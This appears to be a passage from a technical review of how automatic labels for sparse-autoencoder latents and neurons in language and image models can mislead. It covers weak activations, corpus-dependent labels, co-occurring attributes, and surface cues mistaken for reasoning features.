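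Sampling by quantile raised the fuzzing score by 0.04 and the detection score by 0.02, but lowered the embedding score by 0.02. These differences are small compared with the variation between latents. The middle half of the fuzzing scores for top-only labels ran from 0.64 to 0.83.

Labels written from the strongest snippets were better at rejecting non-activating text but worse at recognising activating text, a larger trade-off than the medians show. Their accuracy also fell faster as activations weakened, a loss that a test using only strong activating snippets would have missed. The whole-range labels had an advantage, because they were both written and tested with snippets from across the range. EleutherAI noted that this kind of match should raise scores when discussing its own earlier comparison, which also found whole-range sampling better.

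Two latents from the study by Paulo and colleagues show what each method can get wrong. For the first, the strongest snippets produced a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, which scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Snippets from the whole range produced a label that also included the words "buff" and "Buffy", the television character, and scored 0.95 and 0.93. The label from the strongest snippets had missed the weaker activations on words that only look like "buffer".

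For the second latent, the explainer produced a label about food, eating and leftovers from the strongest snippets, and this label scored 0.89 on both tests. From snippets across the whole activation range, it produced a label about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That label scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely better than guessing.

The scores suggest that the second latent's weak activations also involved food. The food label had an accuracy of 0.89 on a test set in which half the snippets were non-activating. Even if the scorer classified all of those correctly, it must also have correctly classified at least 78% of the activating snippets, which came from every decile. Food was therefore present through most of the range, but the explainer failed to identify it from the more varied sample.

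A larger sample helps only up to a point. Increasing it from 10 to 40 snippets raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76, but increasing it to 60 brought no further improvement.

The comparison of medians is better evidence than either example, because a single latent's score can change a lot when researchers redraw the snippets, while average scores are much steadier. When van der Ben and colleagues repeatedly drew ten snippets from the 100 strongest in Pythia-160M, the choice of draw accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, and the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%. The ten latents that scored highest on one draw were no more likely than chance to be among the top ten on another. The labels from different draws were similar in meaning by two automatic measures, so most of the instability may come from the scoring rather than the labels.

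### Do weak activations count?

Most of a feature's activations are weak, and a label based on the strongest ones often doesn't fit the text where the feature activates weakly. If a label is a claim about when the feature activates, then a label that fits only the strongest activations is false. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* compares this kind of labeling to calling water "the drowning liquid". The post also gives the example of an operator who shuts down an AI whenever its "code error" feature activates above a threshold. The operator would get many false alarms, because the feature also activates on a lot of text without code errors. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the operator would then miss some real errors.

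People who defend peak labels can accept the count and still argue, as Bricken and colleagues do, that interpreting strong activations matters most because they affect the model's output more. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a latent changes the scores for the next token in proportion to its activation, apart from a rescaling step. An activation of 8 therefore has about sixteen times the effect of an activation of 0.5. They expect something similar in larger models, but acknowledge that the argument there is not conclusive.

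This premise concerns the effect of a single activation and leaves open the combined effect of all the weak ones. In the wine example, contracts account for 60% of the active tokens and 29% of the summed activation. Weighting each token by its activation raises the recall of "wine" from 40% to 71%. The label scores much better this way, but it still misses more than a quarter of what the latent contributes. One reply to the forum post recommends this kind of weighting. Bricken and colleagues had already used it for their Arabic latent and found that most of the summed activation came from Arabic text.

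The defence also relies on weak activations being partly noise. Because the directions in a network overlap, an unrelated concept can activate a latent slightly. The SAE may also have learned a direction at a small angle to the one the network uses, which would also produce stray activations. Bricken and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained a second model from a different random starting point, and its SAE also had an Arabic latent. The two latents' activations had a correlation of 0.91, but the second latent was more specific to Arabic at activations between 0 and 1, so some of the first latent's stray activations seem to be accidents of one training run.

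But a weak activation can also carry information. It may reflect uncertainty about whether the concept is present, or a marginal case, as another San Francisco landmark might be for the bridge latent. The latent may instead track a quantity. Suppose a latent's activation rises with the temperature described in a text. The strongest snippets would suggest the label "hot weather", but a low activation would indicate a cold day, and later layers could use that to predict the next word.

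### What happens without the weak activations

The most direct way to settle the dispute is to remove the weak activations and see how the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic reported that setting small activations to zero can make latents more specific to their labels without making the SAE much worse at rebuilding the network's activations. This supports the view that weak activations are noise, but even a small error in the rebuilt activations could matter for the model's output.

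In a reply to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a researcher who had worked on SAEs with the post's author reported that removing small activations harms the model's predictions, though less than removing large ones does. The reply gives no figures, so readers can't tell whether the weak activations of a typical latent account for 2% of its effect or 40%.

The experiments by Bricken and colleagues are more detailed but cover only a few latents. When they removed the Arabic latent's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. The effect was largest at the strongest activations but remained at about half that strength, well above the barely active range where most of the text was not Arabic. They also found that the DNA latent's activation on "5'-", which the automatic check had counted as a mistake, helped the model predict the sequence that followed.

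On this evidence, a strong activation usually matters more than a weak one, but it isn't safe to ignore the weak ones as a group. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" is reasonable for someone who forces the latent to ten times its maximum, as Anthropic did to make Claude talk about the bridge, but it is a poor guide to ordinary text on which the latent is weakly active. A label could avoid this problem by including the activation strength at which it applies, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge, at activations above half the maximum".

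The forum post similarly suggests that people who browse features hide every activation below about half of the latent's maximum. The remaining labels would be more reliable, but the display would be useful only if most tokens have at least one latent above the cut-off. The post includes a request for Anthropic to measure how many do.

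## Labels that change with the dataset

Choosing snippets from a feature's whole activation range helps only if the corpus contains the full variety of text that activates the feature. If nearly all the quoted titles in a corpus are song titles, a neuron that activates on any quoted title will look like a neuron for song titles. The same neuron may get a different label on different text.

Researchers ran into this problem before they used language models to write labels. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues examined neurons in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The questions from the website Quora that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most strongly began with dates and reported events,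 such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. The sentences from novels described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Someone who saw only one of these sets could label the neuron confidently, but the label would not fit the other two.

### Patterns along random directions

To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, Bolukbasi and colleagues used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. BERT puts a marker token at the start of each sentence, and the researchers represented the sentence by the 768 numbers that the last layer produces at that marker. Each number is a "neuron" in their study. They also ranked the sentences along random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 numbers, so there is no reason to expect them to match any concept.

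Pairs of annotators then read sets of ten sentences and looked for a property shared by at least three sentences in each set. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or picked at random.

| Ten sentences chosen by | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | Annotators split | Average number fitting the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.8 |
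| Position along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Chance | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.1 |

The sentences that most strongly activated a random direction looked just as meaningful as those that most strongly activated a neuron. A clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore poor evidence that the neuron represents anything, since a direction with no special role in the network would probably show one too.

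*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the study gives no confidence intervals. With samples this small, the 95% interval runs from about 59% to 93% for neurons and from 4% to 32% for random sentences. The difference between neurons and random sentences is reliable, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference between neurons and random directions.

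On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora, but two things make that figure less reliable. The counts for the separate corpora add up to only 25 sets of sentences, so if the annotators read each neuron's top sentences in all four corpora, they covered about six neurons rather than 25. They could also record several patterns for one set, which would raise the average even if a neuron's patterns were the same in every corpus.

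### Why each corpus has its own pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. One is that the corpora occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space. A simple linear classifier could usually identify which corpus a sentence came from using its 768 activation values. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore come from a different region in each corpus, and may have little in common beyond ranking highest within their own corpus.

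This explains why the patterns differ, but not why there are patterns at all. The second cause is that sentences close together in the space tend to resemble each other. The ten northernmost towns in Norway are alike because they are near one another, and a visitor who saw only those towns might conclude that "north" means fishing. Similarly, the top ten sentences may share a subject because they are neighbours, whichever direction was used to select them.

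To test this, the researchers compared the similarities among a set's top sentences with the similarities between those sentences and their nearest neighbours in the whole space. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions, the overlap averaged 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0004), but both overlaps are tiny. The results better support the claim that closeness contributes to the patterns than the researchers' conclusion that it is the main source.

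A few odd sentences also appear in the top ten for many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric did so for 56 neurons, and the 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places. Several neurons looked like detectors of nested quotation marks simply because they shared these outliers. Outliers don't fully explain the illusion, though, because it persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 10% of questions.

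The third cause is that people see patterns that aren't there. The six annotators reported between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per set. But seeing false patterns can't explain the main result by itself, because the annotators agreed on a pattern in only 14% of the random sets.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Some of BERT's directions do have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model could represent a concept:

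- **Global concept:** there is a direction along which the concept becomes more common from any starting point in the space.
- **Dataset-level concept:** there is such a direction, but it works only in the region that one corpus occupies.
- **Local concept:** sentences about the concept form a cluster, and no direction leads steadily towards more of them.

A label for a global concept should still hold when the corpus changes. A label for a dataset-level concept is right about the corpus it came from but may be wrong about others. A label for a local concept is even less reliable, because it describes only the region where the most strongly activating sentences lie and may fail on weaker activations in the same corpus.

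The researchers looked for global and dataset-level concepts by using individual tokens as stand-ins. They took the 915 tokens that appeared at least 100 times in every corpus, sorted each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation, and checked whether each token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group.

| Steady trend in | Share of neuron–token pairs |
|---|---|
| One given corpus | 22.7–29.6% |
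| Two given corpora | 7.4–10.9% |
| Three given corpora | 3.0–4.2% |
| All four | 1.9% |

Five groups can be ordered in 120 ways, two of which are steady trends, so chance alone would produce a steady trend in 1.7% of pairs in one corpus. The 1.9% of pairs with steady trends in all four corpora is close to that figure but far above its own chance rate, which would be about one in 13 million if the corpora were independent. BERT therefore has some global directions, but they are a minority. Only six to eight of every hundred steady trends in a single corpus also appear in the other three.

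The tokens with the most such trends were the quotation mark and common words like "can", "is" and "are", whereas the subjects people noticed in the top sentences were things like song titles or historical events. The test may miss some global concepts because a novel and an encyclopedia can express the same concept in different words.

A stronger reading of the illusion is that the neurons encode none of the concepts people find in datasets. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, attribute this conclusion to Bolukbasi and colleagues, who left open the possibility of global concepts. Baeumel and colleagues' own experiment offers some support for the stronger reading. For 924 BERT neurons, they started from a random input vector and adjusted it step by step to activate the neuron as strongly as possible.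 The resulting vectors didn't resemble the vector of any word, and they produced an average activation of 42.5. The most activating word in BERT's vocabulary produced an average of 1.3, about 3% as much. But no text could give BERT such vectors as input, so a neuron's response to them may be irrelevant to how it responds to sentences.

### From BERT to automatic labels

The study involved no explainer and no written labels of the modern kind. To get from its result to the claim that automatic labels depend on their dataset, one has to accept five further statements:

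1. The explainer reads snippets from a single corpus.
2. The snippets share a pattern even when the feature doesn't stand for it.
3. The explainer presents that pattern as what the feature responds to.
4. The pattern fails to hold in other corpora.
5. Grading the label on the same corpus doesn't expose the failure.

Most labelling pipelines use a single corpus, but that corpus can be very mixed. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that a mixture may avoid the illusion. They used prompts from the Pile, which combines code, books, academic writing and other sources. In each of 50 cases, the prompts that most strongly activated a neuron came from at least two of these sources, and typically from four. The researchers also chose "next-token neurons", whose output promotes one particular token, reasoning that a neuron with such a specific effect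 should behave consistently across contexts.

This is a reason for hope, but Neo and colleagues didn't test it by comparing labels from different parts of the Pile. They acknowledge that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text. That was common in the BERT study. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activations in two corpora, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other 62% of cases, the top ten sentences from the merged corpora would all have come from one corpus. A mixed corpus therefore protects a label only if the snippets shown to the explainer are mixed too.

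It is less certain that the snippets for a modern feature would share a misleading pattern. BERT's marker token summarises a whole sentence, so the top ten can match in subject, length, grammar or punctuation. An explainer today is usually shown which tokens activated the feature, which rules out many of these readings. The "neurons" in the BERT study are also coordinates of the layer's output, while the GPT-2 XL neurons that OpenAI labelled are inside the layers. There, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the network more likely to use them individually. SAE latents should be safer still, because each is inactive on nearly all text, whereas a random direction ranks every sentence and so always has a top ten.

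Replacing the human annotators with a language model probably makes over-reading worse. The human annotators could say that a set had no pattern, and often did, but the usual labelling prompts give an explainer model little opportunity to say so. Explainers can also supply themes for features that have none.

Grading the label is unlikely to catch the error. If neuron 221 was labeled "questions about the meaning of songs" based on Quora text, new Quora snippets that activate it would also mostly be questions about songs. The label would score well without any test of how the neuron responds to novels.

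### SAE latents on unfamiliar text

No one has yet shown that labels for SAE latents fail when the corpus changes. Van der Ben and colleagues nearly repeated the BERT study with latents. They labelled and graded the same latents separately on the Pile, general web text, Wikipedia and computer code. The scores were very unstable. In Pythia-160M, stable differences between latents accounted for only 3% of the variation in simulation scores and 15% of the variation in detection scores. The ten latents that scored highest on the Pile were no more likely than chance to be in the top ten on the web text, although the two corpora are similar.

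But these results don't show that the labels were specific to their corpus. Merely redrawing the snippets from one corpus disrupts simulation scores just as badly, and detection scores nearly as badly (18%). The labels also stayed similar in meaning by two automatic measures, which would be surprising if they had changed as much as those for neuron 221 would have. (Such measures can give high values to short phrases that have little to do with each other, so this is weak reassurance.)

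A more direct test keeps the label and changes the text. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) did this across languages, using Neuronpedia's labels for latents in Google's Gemma 3 27B and 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. People write Serbian in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one into the other exactly, so the two versions of a sentence have the same words and meaning.

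Karne selected latents that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it and whose labels described content. If such a label is true, the latent should also activate on other versions of the sentence. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it stayed silent:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
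| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

One latent labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, in Russian and in Serbian written in Latin letters, but not on the same Serbian sentence in Cyrillic. Such cases, which Karne calls misses, lower the label's precision, not its recall. The label is too broad because it omits the condition that the text must be in a familiar form.

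The gap between English and Serbian is somewhat inflated because the test included only latents that were active on the original English sentence. The comparison between the alphabets doesn't have this bias. By layer 53, the latents failed on Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as on Latin, and meaning can't be the reason. Karne attributes the difference to the model having seen much less Serbian in Cyrillic. English is the main language of 40–45% of web pages in a large public crawl, Russian of 6–7% and Serbian of under 0.3%, and most online Serbian uses Latin letters. A more general latent may activate in place of the silent one, in which case the failure may have little effect on the model itself.

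The effect is much milder than in BERT. Even in the worst case, the latents activated about two-thirds of the time, so the labels generally had the right subject but the wrong range. That range is hard to discover from the usual evidence, a latent's top examples. When Karne checked a sample of the failing latents, their labels were mostly accurate for those examples.

The problem remains even in a multilingual corpus if the top snippets come from only a few languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports an average precision of 0.85 for its labels but a recall of 0.64. It attributes the lower recall to labels that mainly reflect top examples from one or a few languages and miss weaker activations in the others.

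Some labels do transfer. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a latent in Llama 3.1 8B whose label came from RAGTruth, a dataset for studying unsupported statements in model answers. The label also matched the latent's top examples in the text used to train the SAE. Using only the label, GPT-5 predicted the latent's activation on 24 new RAGTruth cases with a correlation of 0.67. However, this is only one latent, and the numerical test used only RAGTruth cases, so the evidence that the label transfers comes from reading the top examples.

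### Attributes that occur together in images

Image datasets produce the same error when two attributes tend to appear in the same pictures. If nearly every horse in a dataset has a rider, the top images for a horse feature and a rider feature will look much alike, and the explainer may mistake one for the other in its label.

The choice of images can change a label even when there is no explainer to misread them. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used a method that labels a neuron with the object whose human-marked areas best overlap the areas where the neuron is active. They labelled 123 neurons of a scene-recognition network twice, once with each of two standard image datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. About half the neurons got very different labels (60 in the main text, 69 in the appendix). Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool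 table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

The datasets differ in how often objects appear and in which objects appear together. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images, and Pascal's bedrooms tend to show a person or animal asleep on the bed. The neurons could also be polysemantic, with each dataset bringing out a different meaning. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject this explanation because only 7 of the 69 neurons responded strongly to both of their labels. But a neuron can't overlap much with an object that a dataset rarely shows, so the check may have missed some neurons with two meanings.

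In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) tested labels against known answers by training simple detectors for attributes of computer-generated faces and having the language model GPT-4.1 label each detector from example images. It labeled the detector for blonde hair "Light blonde hair and pale pigmentation" and the one for headphones "Wearing a headset with microphone". GPT-4.1 may have added pale skin because it accompanied blonde hair in the examples. Or the detector may have learned to use pale skin, in which case the label is accurate and the intended name is wrong.

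Meissen and colleagues also worked out how well a wrong label can score. Suppose a feature tracks headphones with precision and recall both equal to φ, but its label mentions headsets with microphones. Let *c* be the share of headphone images that show such a headset, and assume that the same share of headset images count as headphone images. If the feature's mistakes have nothing to do with microphones, then approximately

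precision = P(label fits | feature active) ≈ c × φ

Recall is also *c* × φ, and so is the F1. With *c* = 0.9 and a perfect feature, the wrong label scores 0.9, the same as a correct label for a feature with φ = 0.9. But *c* depends on the dataset, not the feature, so the wrong label's score would fall sharply on images where few headphones have microphones. Grading on the original dataset can't reveal this, and the same holds for text.

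One remedy is to show the explainer pairs of images that differ only in the concept. Meissen and colleagues made such pairs with an image generator, which could, for example, produce the same face with and without glasses. On the synthetic faces, the average F1 of the labels was 62.0% with no contrasting images, 65.9% with random ones and 67.2% with generated pairs. On microscope images of tissue and on satellite images, generated pairs did worse than random images, by about 8 and 4 percentage points respectively. The researchers' explanation is that removing "open water" from a satellite image, unlike removing glasses from a face, means replacing most of the picture.

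Real images selected to differ from the activating ones only in the concept did worse than random images on all three datasets, probably because such close matches hardly exist in real data. Since the grading images came from the same datasets as the examples, a label for an attribute that tends to vary with the concept could still score nearly as well as a correct one. The small gain on faces may therefore understate how many wrong labels the generated pairs corrected.

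## Surface words mistaken for meanings, and the reverse

In text, the attributes that most often occur together are a word and its meaning. A feature that activates on "wait" may detect the word itself, or it may detect a change of plan, which people often announce with "wait". An explainer that guesses wrong will write a label that is wrong in one of two opposite ways. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, present a tool for checking labels by eye and give each error a name:

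- **Missed context:** the label leaves out a topic, domain or tone that the activating snippets share. Typically it names the marked words instead.
- **Missed syntax:** the label leaves out a shared surface pattern, such as part of a word or an ending. Typically it names a concept instead. ("Syntax" here includes spelling.)

A label that misses context is usually too broad, like "the word 'stop'" for a feature that activates on "stop" only when "don't" also appears. A label that misses syntax, by describing a meaning when the feature detects a particular word, is often both too broad and too narrow. If the feature detects the word "wait", the label "changes of plan" wrongly includes changes of plan expressed in other words and excludes "wait" on an airport sign.

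To tell the two kinds of feature apart, a researcher needs text in which the word and the meaning come separately. The last two sentences in this table are from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*:

| Text | Feature for the word "wait" | Feature for changes of plan |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait, this road is closed, try the other one" | Active | Active |
| "Please wait by the entrance" | Active | Silent |
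| "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" | Silent | Active |

If most of the activating snippets resemble the first row, they fit both labels equally well.

GPT-5 missed the syntax when it labelled the "Hates" latent in Llama 3.1 8B. It apparently generalised from one word to its grammatical class, third-person singular verbs ending in "-s".

The replacement label, about film titles containing "Hates", is less certain to be right. He and colleagues show one text for each label. The successful text, which produced more than four times the highest activation stored on Neuronpedia, contains both the word and the titles. Testing the latent on "She hates the rain" and on a list of films without "Hates" would show whether it activates only when both are present. If the word alone activates it, the new label is too narrow.

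### Why explainers confuse the two

The usual prompt marks the active tokens, which helps the explainer label a feature that detects a particular word. But if a feature detects legal language and is most active on "shall", the marks emphasise "shall", and the explainer has to infer from the text alone that every snippet comes from a contract.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, compared an ordinary SAE, trained on single tokens, with one trained on the average activation over a whole conversation turn. The labelling prompts marked active tokens for the ordinary SAE but gave only one activation per turn for the turn-averaged SAE. In one test, a model had answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 (it is 88). The labels of the ordinary SAE's active latents mentioned digits and place values, while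 the turn-averaged SAE had a latent labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles".

Marking tokens can't explain all of that difference. Der and colleagues also trained a hybrid SAE on both single tokens and averages, and one of its labels mentioned incorrect answers too, even though the explainer's prompts marked tokens. An explainer can evidently describe context despite the marks when a feature responds to it. The researchers picked these examples by hand to illustrate a contrast, so they don't show how often it happens.

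Wang and colleagues gave their explainer unmarked passages of 128 tokens and the opposite instruction, to describe a topic, style or purpose and not to search for a trigger token. This should reduce missed context, but it practically rules out the correct label for a latent that does detect one word. Wang and colleagues used this prompt for every SAE they compared, so it may have put SAEs with many word detectors at a disadvantage.

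Tokenisation also hides surface patterns. Kim and colleagues show two latents in Gemma 2 9B that activate on tokens starting with "sta". A person would immediately see the shared letters in "start" and "stable", but an explainer receives each word as a single unit, as it did with the latent for words ending in "u", and may look for a shared meaning.

Short snippets cause the reverse problem by removing context. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) note in *Tokenized SAEs* that a token's activations depend only on the text up to that point. If the active token is in the middle of a 32-token snippet, the explainer sees only about 16 tokens that could have influenced it. A feature that activates on "held" only in court judgments might be labeled "the word 'held'" if the evidence that the document is a judgment came two pages earlier.

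Comparing a label's scores can sometimes show which error occurred. According to Kim and colleagues, a low fuzzing score with a high detection score suggests that the label describes the right context but omits the token pattern. For example, suppose a latent activates on "until" in recipes and its label is "cooking instructions". A scorer can use that label to pick out the recipes, but not to determine whether the marks belong on "until" or "flour". A label that omits the context is harder to spot because it is usually too broad, and random snippets rarely expose that.

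### Testing features named for reasoning

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and several research groups have looked for SAE latents that represent this reasoning. They usually find candidates by comparing activations on reasoning text and other text. But reasoning text has its own vocabulary, including "wait", "but" and "let", so a latent could distinguish the two kinds of text just by detecting such words. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility.

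They first chose candidates in the usual way. One source of reasoning text was a set of 1,000 hard mathematics problems with worked reasoning, and another was a collection of general questions with written-out reasoning. The comparison text came from the Pile. For each latent, the researchers took the highest activation in each 64-token passage and calculated a standardised difference called Cohen's *d*:

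d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) ÷ pooled standard deviation

They kept the 100 latents with the largest *d* for each combination of model, layer, dataset and ranking method. These latents became candidate "reasoning features" through contrastive selection, which relies only on the difference in activation. No explainer had labelled them.

Next, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that most activated each candidate and inserted a few of them into passages from the Pile. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage or inserting two common word pairs. Three tokens make up about 5% of a 64-token passage, and they add no reasoning. The researchers then calculated *d* again, this time between altered and unaltered passages, and classified each latent by its largest response.

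| Effect of the inserted tokens | *d* | Range across 14 main configurations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 23–66% | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5–0.8 | 6–16% | 12% |
| Small | 0.2–0.5 | 14–25% | 18% |
| Little or none | below 0.2, or not significant | 10–55% | 26% |

Ma and colleagues summarise this as 45–90% of candidates activating after the insertion. That range includes small effects, and "activate" means that the average activation rose, not that a silent latent switched on. The range covers the 14 main configurations, and across all 22 it is 43–96%. In two older models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at most 8% of candidates showed a large effect.

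Of the 14 main configurations, the one with the most unaffected candidates (55%) had a mean candidate activation of 417 on unaltered passages, 550 with a few tokens inserted and 558 on reasoning text, so the inserted tokens closed almost the whole gap in the mean. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so for the typical latent they closed only about a third of the gap.

Taking the best of eight methods could inflate the results, but probably not by much. With 500 passages in each group, random variation alone would produce a *d* of 0.2 or more in at least one of eight attempts less than 1% of the time. A more serious weakness is that the comparison used unaltered passages, not passages with three unrelated tokens inserted. Some of the rise could come from disrupting the text, especially since inserting tokens at the very start worked best for 70% of the latents in the configuration the researchers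 examined most closely.

### Counterexamples and paraphrases

Inserting tokens had little effect on about a quarter of the candidates. These might respond to reasoning, or to a longer phrase or writing style that three tokens can't imitate. Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 of them in each configuration against a strict definition, which requires a genuine reasoning feature to activate on reasoning, even when it is paraphrased, and not on other text that uses the same phrases.

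Gemini 3 Pro read each latent's strongest tokens and passages, guessed what the latent detects and wrote two kinds of test:

- **Text without reasoning that fits the guess.** It counted against the latent if it produced more than half the latent's highest activation on reasoning text.
- **Paraphrases of reasoning that activated the latent.** They counted against it if they produced less than 5% of that maximum.

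Gemini could revise its guess and try again for up to ten rounds, stopping once it had three successes of each kind. After these rounds, it classified none of the 248 latents in the main configurations as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence in 236 cases.

"Reasoning" is a poor label for two latents in Gemma 3 4B, because both activated on passages that involve little thought. The first was active on passages that broke a calculation or a plan into steps, but also on instructions for packing china, in which the speaker wraps the plates "separately" and the cups "individually". The second activated on "effectively", "thoroughly" and similar adverbs near "first" and "I", including in an account of someone stocking a break room with coffee.

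The paraphrases are less convincing. In one original passage, a speaker works out how to answer a question about AI research ("I first needed to consider", "I thought about"). The paraphrase says only that generative AI is advancing quickly. It removes the deliberation as well as the wording, so a genuine reasoning feature might well not activate on it. Some of the counterexamples also describe practical planning, which may or may not count as reasoning, depending on the definition.

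The procedure also finds exceptions without measuring how common they are. With five texts of each kind per round, Gemini could write up to 50 and needed only three that worked. A label such as "reasoning" can fail that test and still fit most of the ordinary text that activates the latent. Three exceptions matter a great deal to someone who wants a monitor that nobody can evade by rewording, but they may not matter to someone browsing features.

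Finally, Ma and colleagues amplified three candidate latents in Gemma 3 12B by adding each latent's decoder direction to the network's internal state at twice the latent's maximum activation. They then tested the model on competition mathematics (AIME) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

The model scored 37.9% on GPQA without amplification. Amplifying the first latent lowered the score to 13.6%, the second to 20.2% and the third to 33.3%. On AIME, the score fell from 26.7% to 20.0% with the first latent and to 10.0% with the second, but did not change with the third.

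The researchers describe the changes as minimal, but accuracy on GPQA fell from 37.9% to 13.6%. GPQA questions have four options, so 13.6% is worse than guessing and suggests that the intervention damaged the model's ability to give a usable answer. None of the three latents improved reasoning, but pushing a real reasoning feature to twice its maximum might also do damage. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what the latents represent, and the researchers don't regard steering as a reliable test of that.

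### Why sparsity might favour a cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why an SAE might learn the cue and lose the reasoning. They model the activation vector on reasoning text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here *v*₁ is a single direction for a stable cue, such as "wait", which is always present with strength *a*. The vector *g* represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, spread randomly and evenly over the other *k* − 1 directions. The model assumes, in the SAE's favor, that the SAE already has one latent for each of the *k* directions.

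Training rewards an SAE for rebuilding *h* accurately and penalises it for the total activation it uses. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the best compromise is to shrink every activation by λ/2 and set to zero any that was smaller than that. The cue's latent ends up with

z₁ = max(a − λ/2, 0)

so a strong cue loses only a little. The varied part consists of many small activations, most of which fall below the cut-off. The average squared size of what remains of it is at most

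b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) ÷ u,  where u = λ√(k − 1) ÷ 2b

Suppose the cue and the varied part are equally large (*a* = *b* = 1) and λ = 0.4. The cue keeps 80% of its strength, or 64% of its squared size. If the varied part covers 100 directions, *u* is 2 and at most 5.4% of that part's squared size remains. With 400 directions, *u* is 4 and less than 0.01% remains. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the largest activations.

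The formula shows that a sparse code keeps what is stable and drops what is spread out, but not that the stable part is a *word*. If the network had one consistent direction for "I am reasoning now", that direction could be *v*₁, and the theorem would imply that the SAE keeps it. The argument assumes that reasoning has no such direction, which is the point in dispute. Ma and colleagues present the model as a motivation for their experiments, so the evidence for their conclusion has to come from the experiments.

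### How far the results extend

Ma and colleagues limit their claim to single latents chosen by contrastive selection. Many latents together could represent reasoning even if no single latent does, and a latent could respond to both a cue and the reasoning around it. They add that the cue may be part of how reasoning is expressed. If so, a model that writes "wait" is more likely to write a correction, and a latent for "wait" could help produce a change of plan without representing one. "Backtracking" would then be a false label for when the latent activates but a defensible description of its effect.

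Wang and colleagues got better latents by training SAEs on Qwen3.5 9B activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, instead of on single-token activations. They chose a latent for each of five kinds of reasoning and tested it on rewritten passages. When the researchers removed the cue words for backtracking, the latent from an SAE trained to reconstruct these averages still detected backtracking in 66% of passages, while the latents from two token-level SAEs detected it in under 5%.

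The test was harder for the token-level SAEs because the rewriting removed the words that had activated their latents. The result still supports the view that those latents depended on cues. It also suggests that the failure Ma and colleagues found may come partly from training SAEs on single tokens and may not apply to sparse latents in general.

Labels written by an explainer carry the same risk, because top snippets can contain a cue and a concept together, just as a reasoning dataset can. The same tests work on any label, whatever its origin. The 45–90% figure doesn't carry over, however, because contrastive selection names a latent after the dataset without checking which tokens activate it, whereas an explainer is usually shown those tokens and could name them. In the second stage of the experiment, Gemini was given the strongest tokens and the results of its own tests, and it described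 the latents as responding to phrases such as "First, I need to" rather than as detecting reasoning.

### How many latents detect surface patterns

The risk of missed syntax depends on how many latents a surface rule can describe. Estimates differ enormously, mostly because researchers count different things.

| Study | SAE | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dooms and Wilhelm | GPT-2 Small | Latents that mainly rebuild common single tokens | 35–45% |
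| Dooms and Wilhelm | GPT-2 Small | Latents that mainly rebuild common token pairs | Almost 70% |
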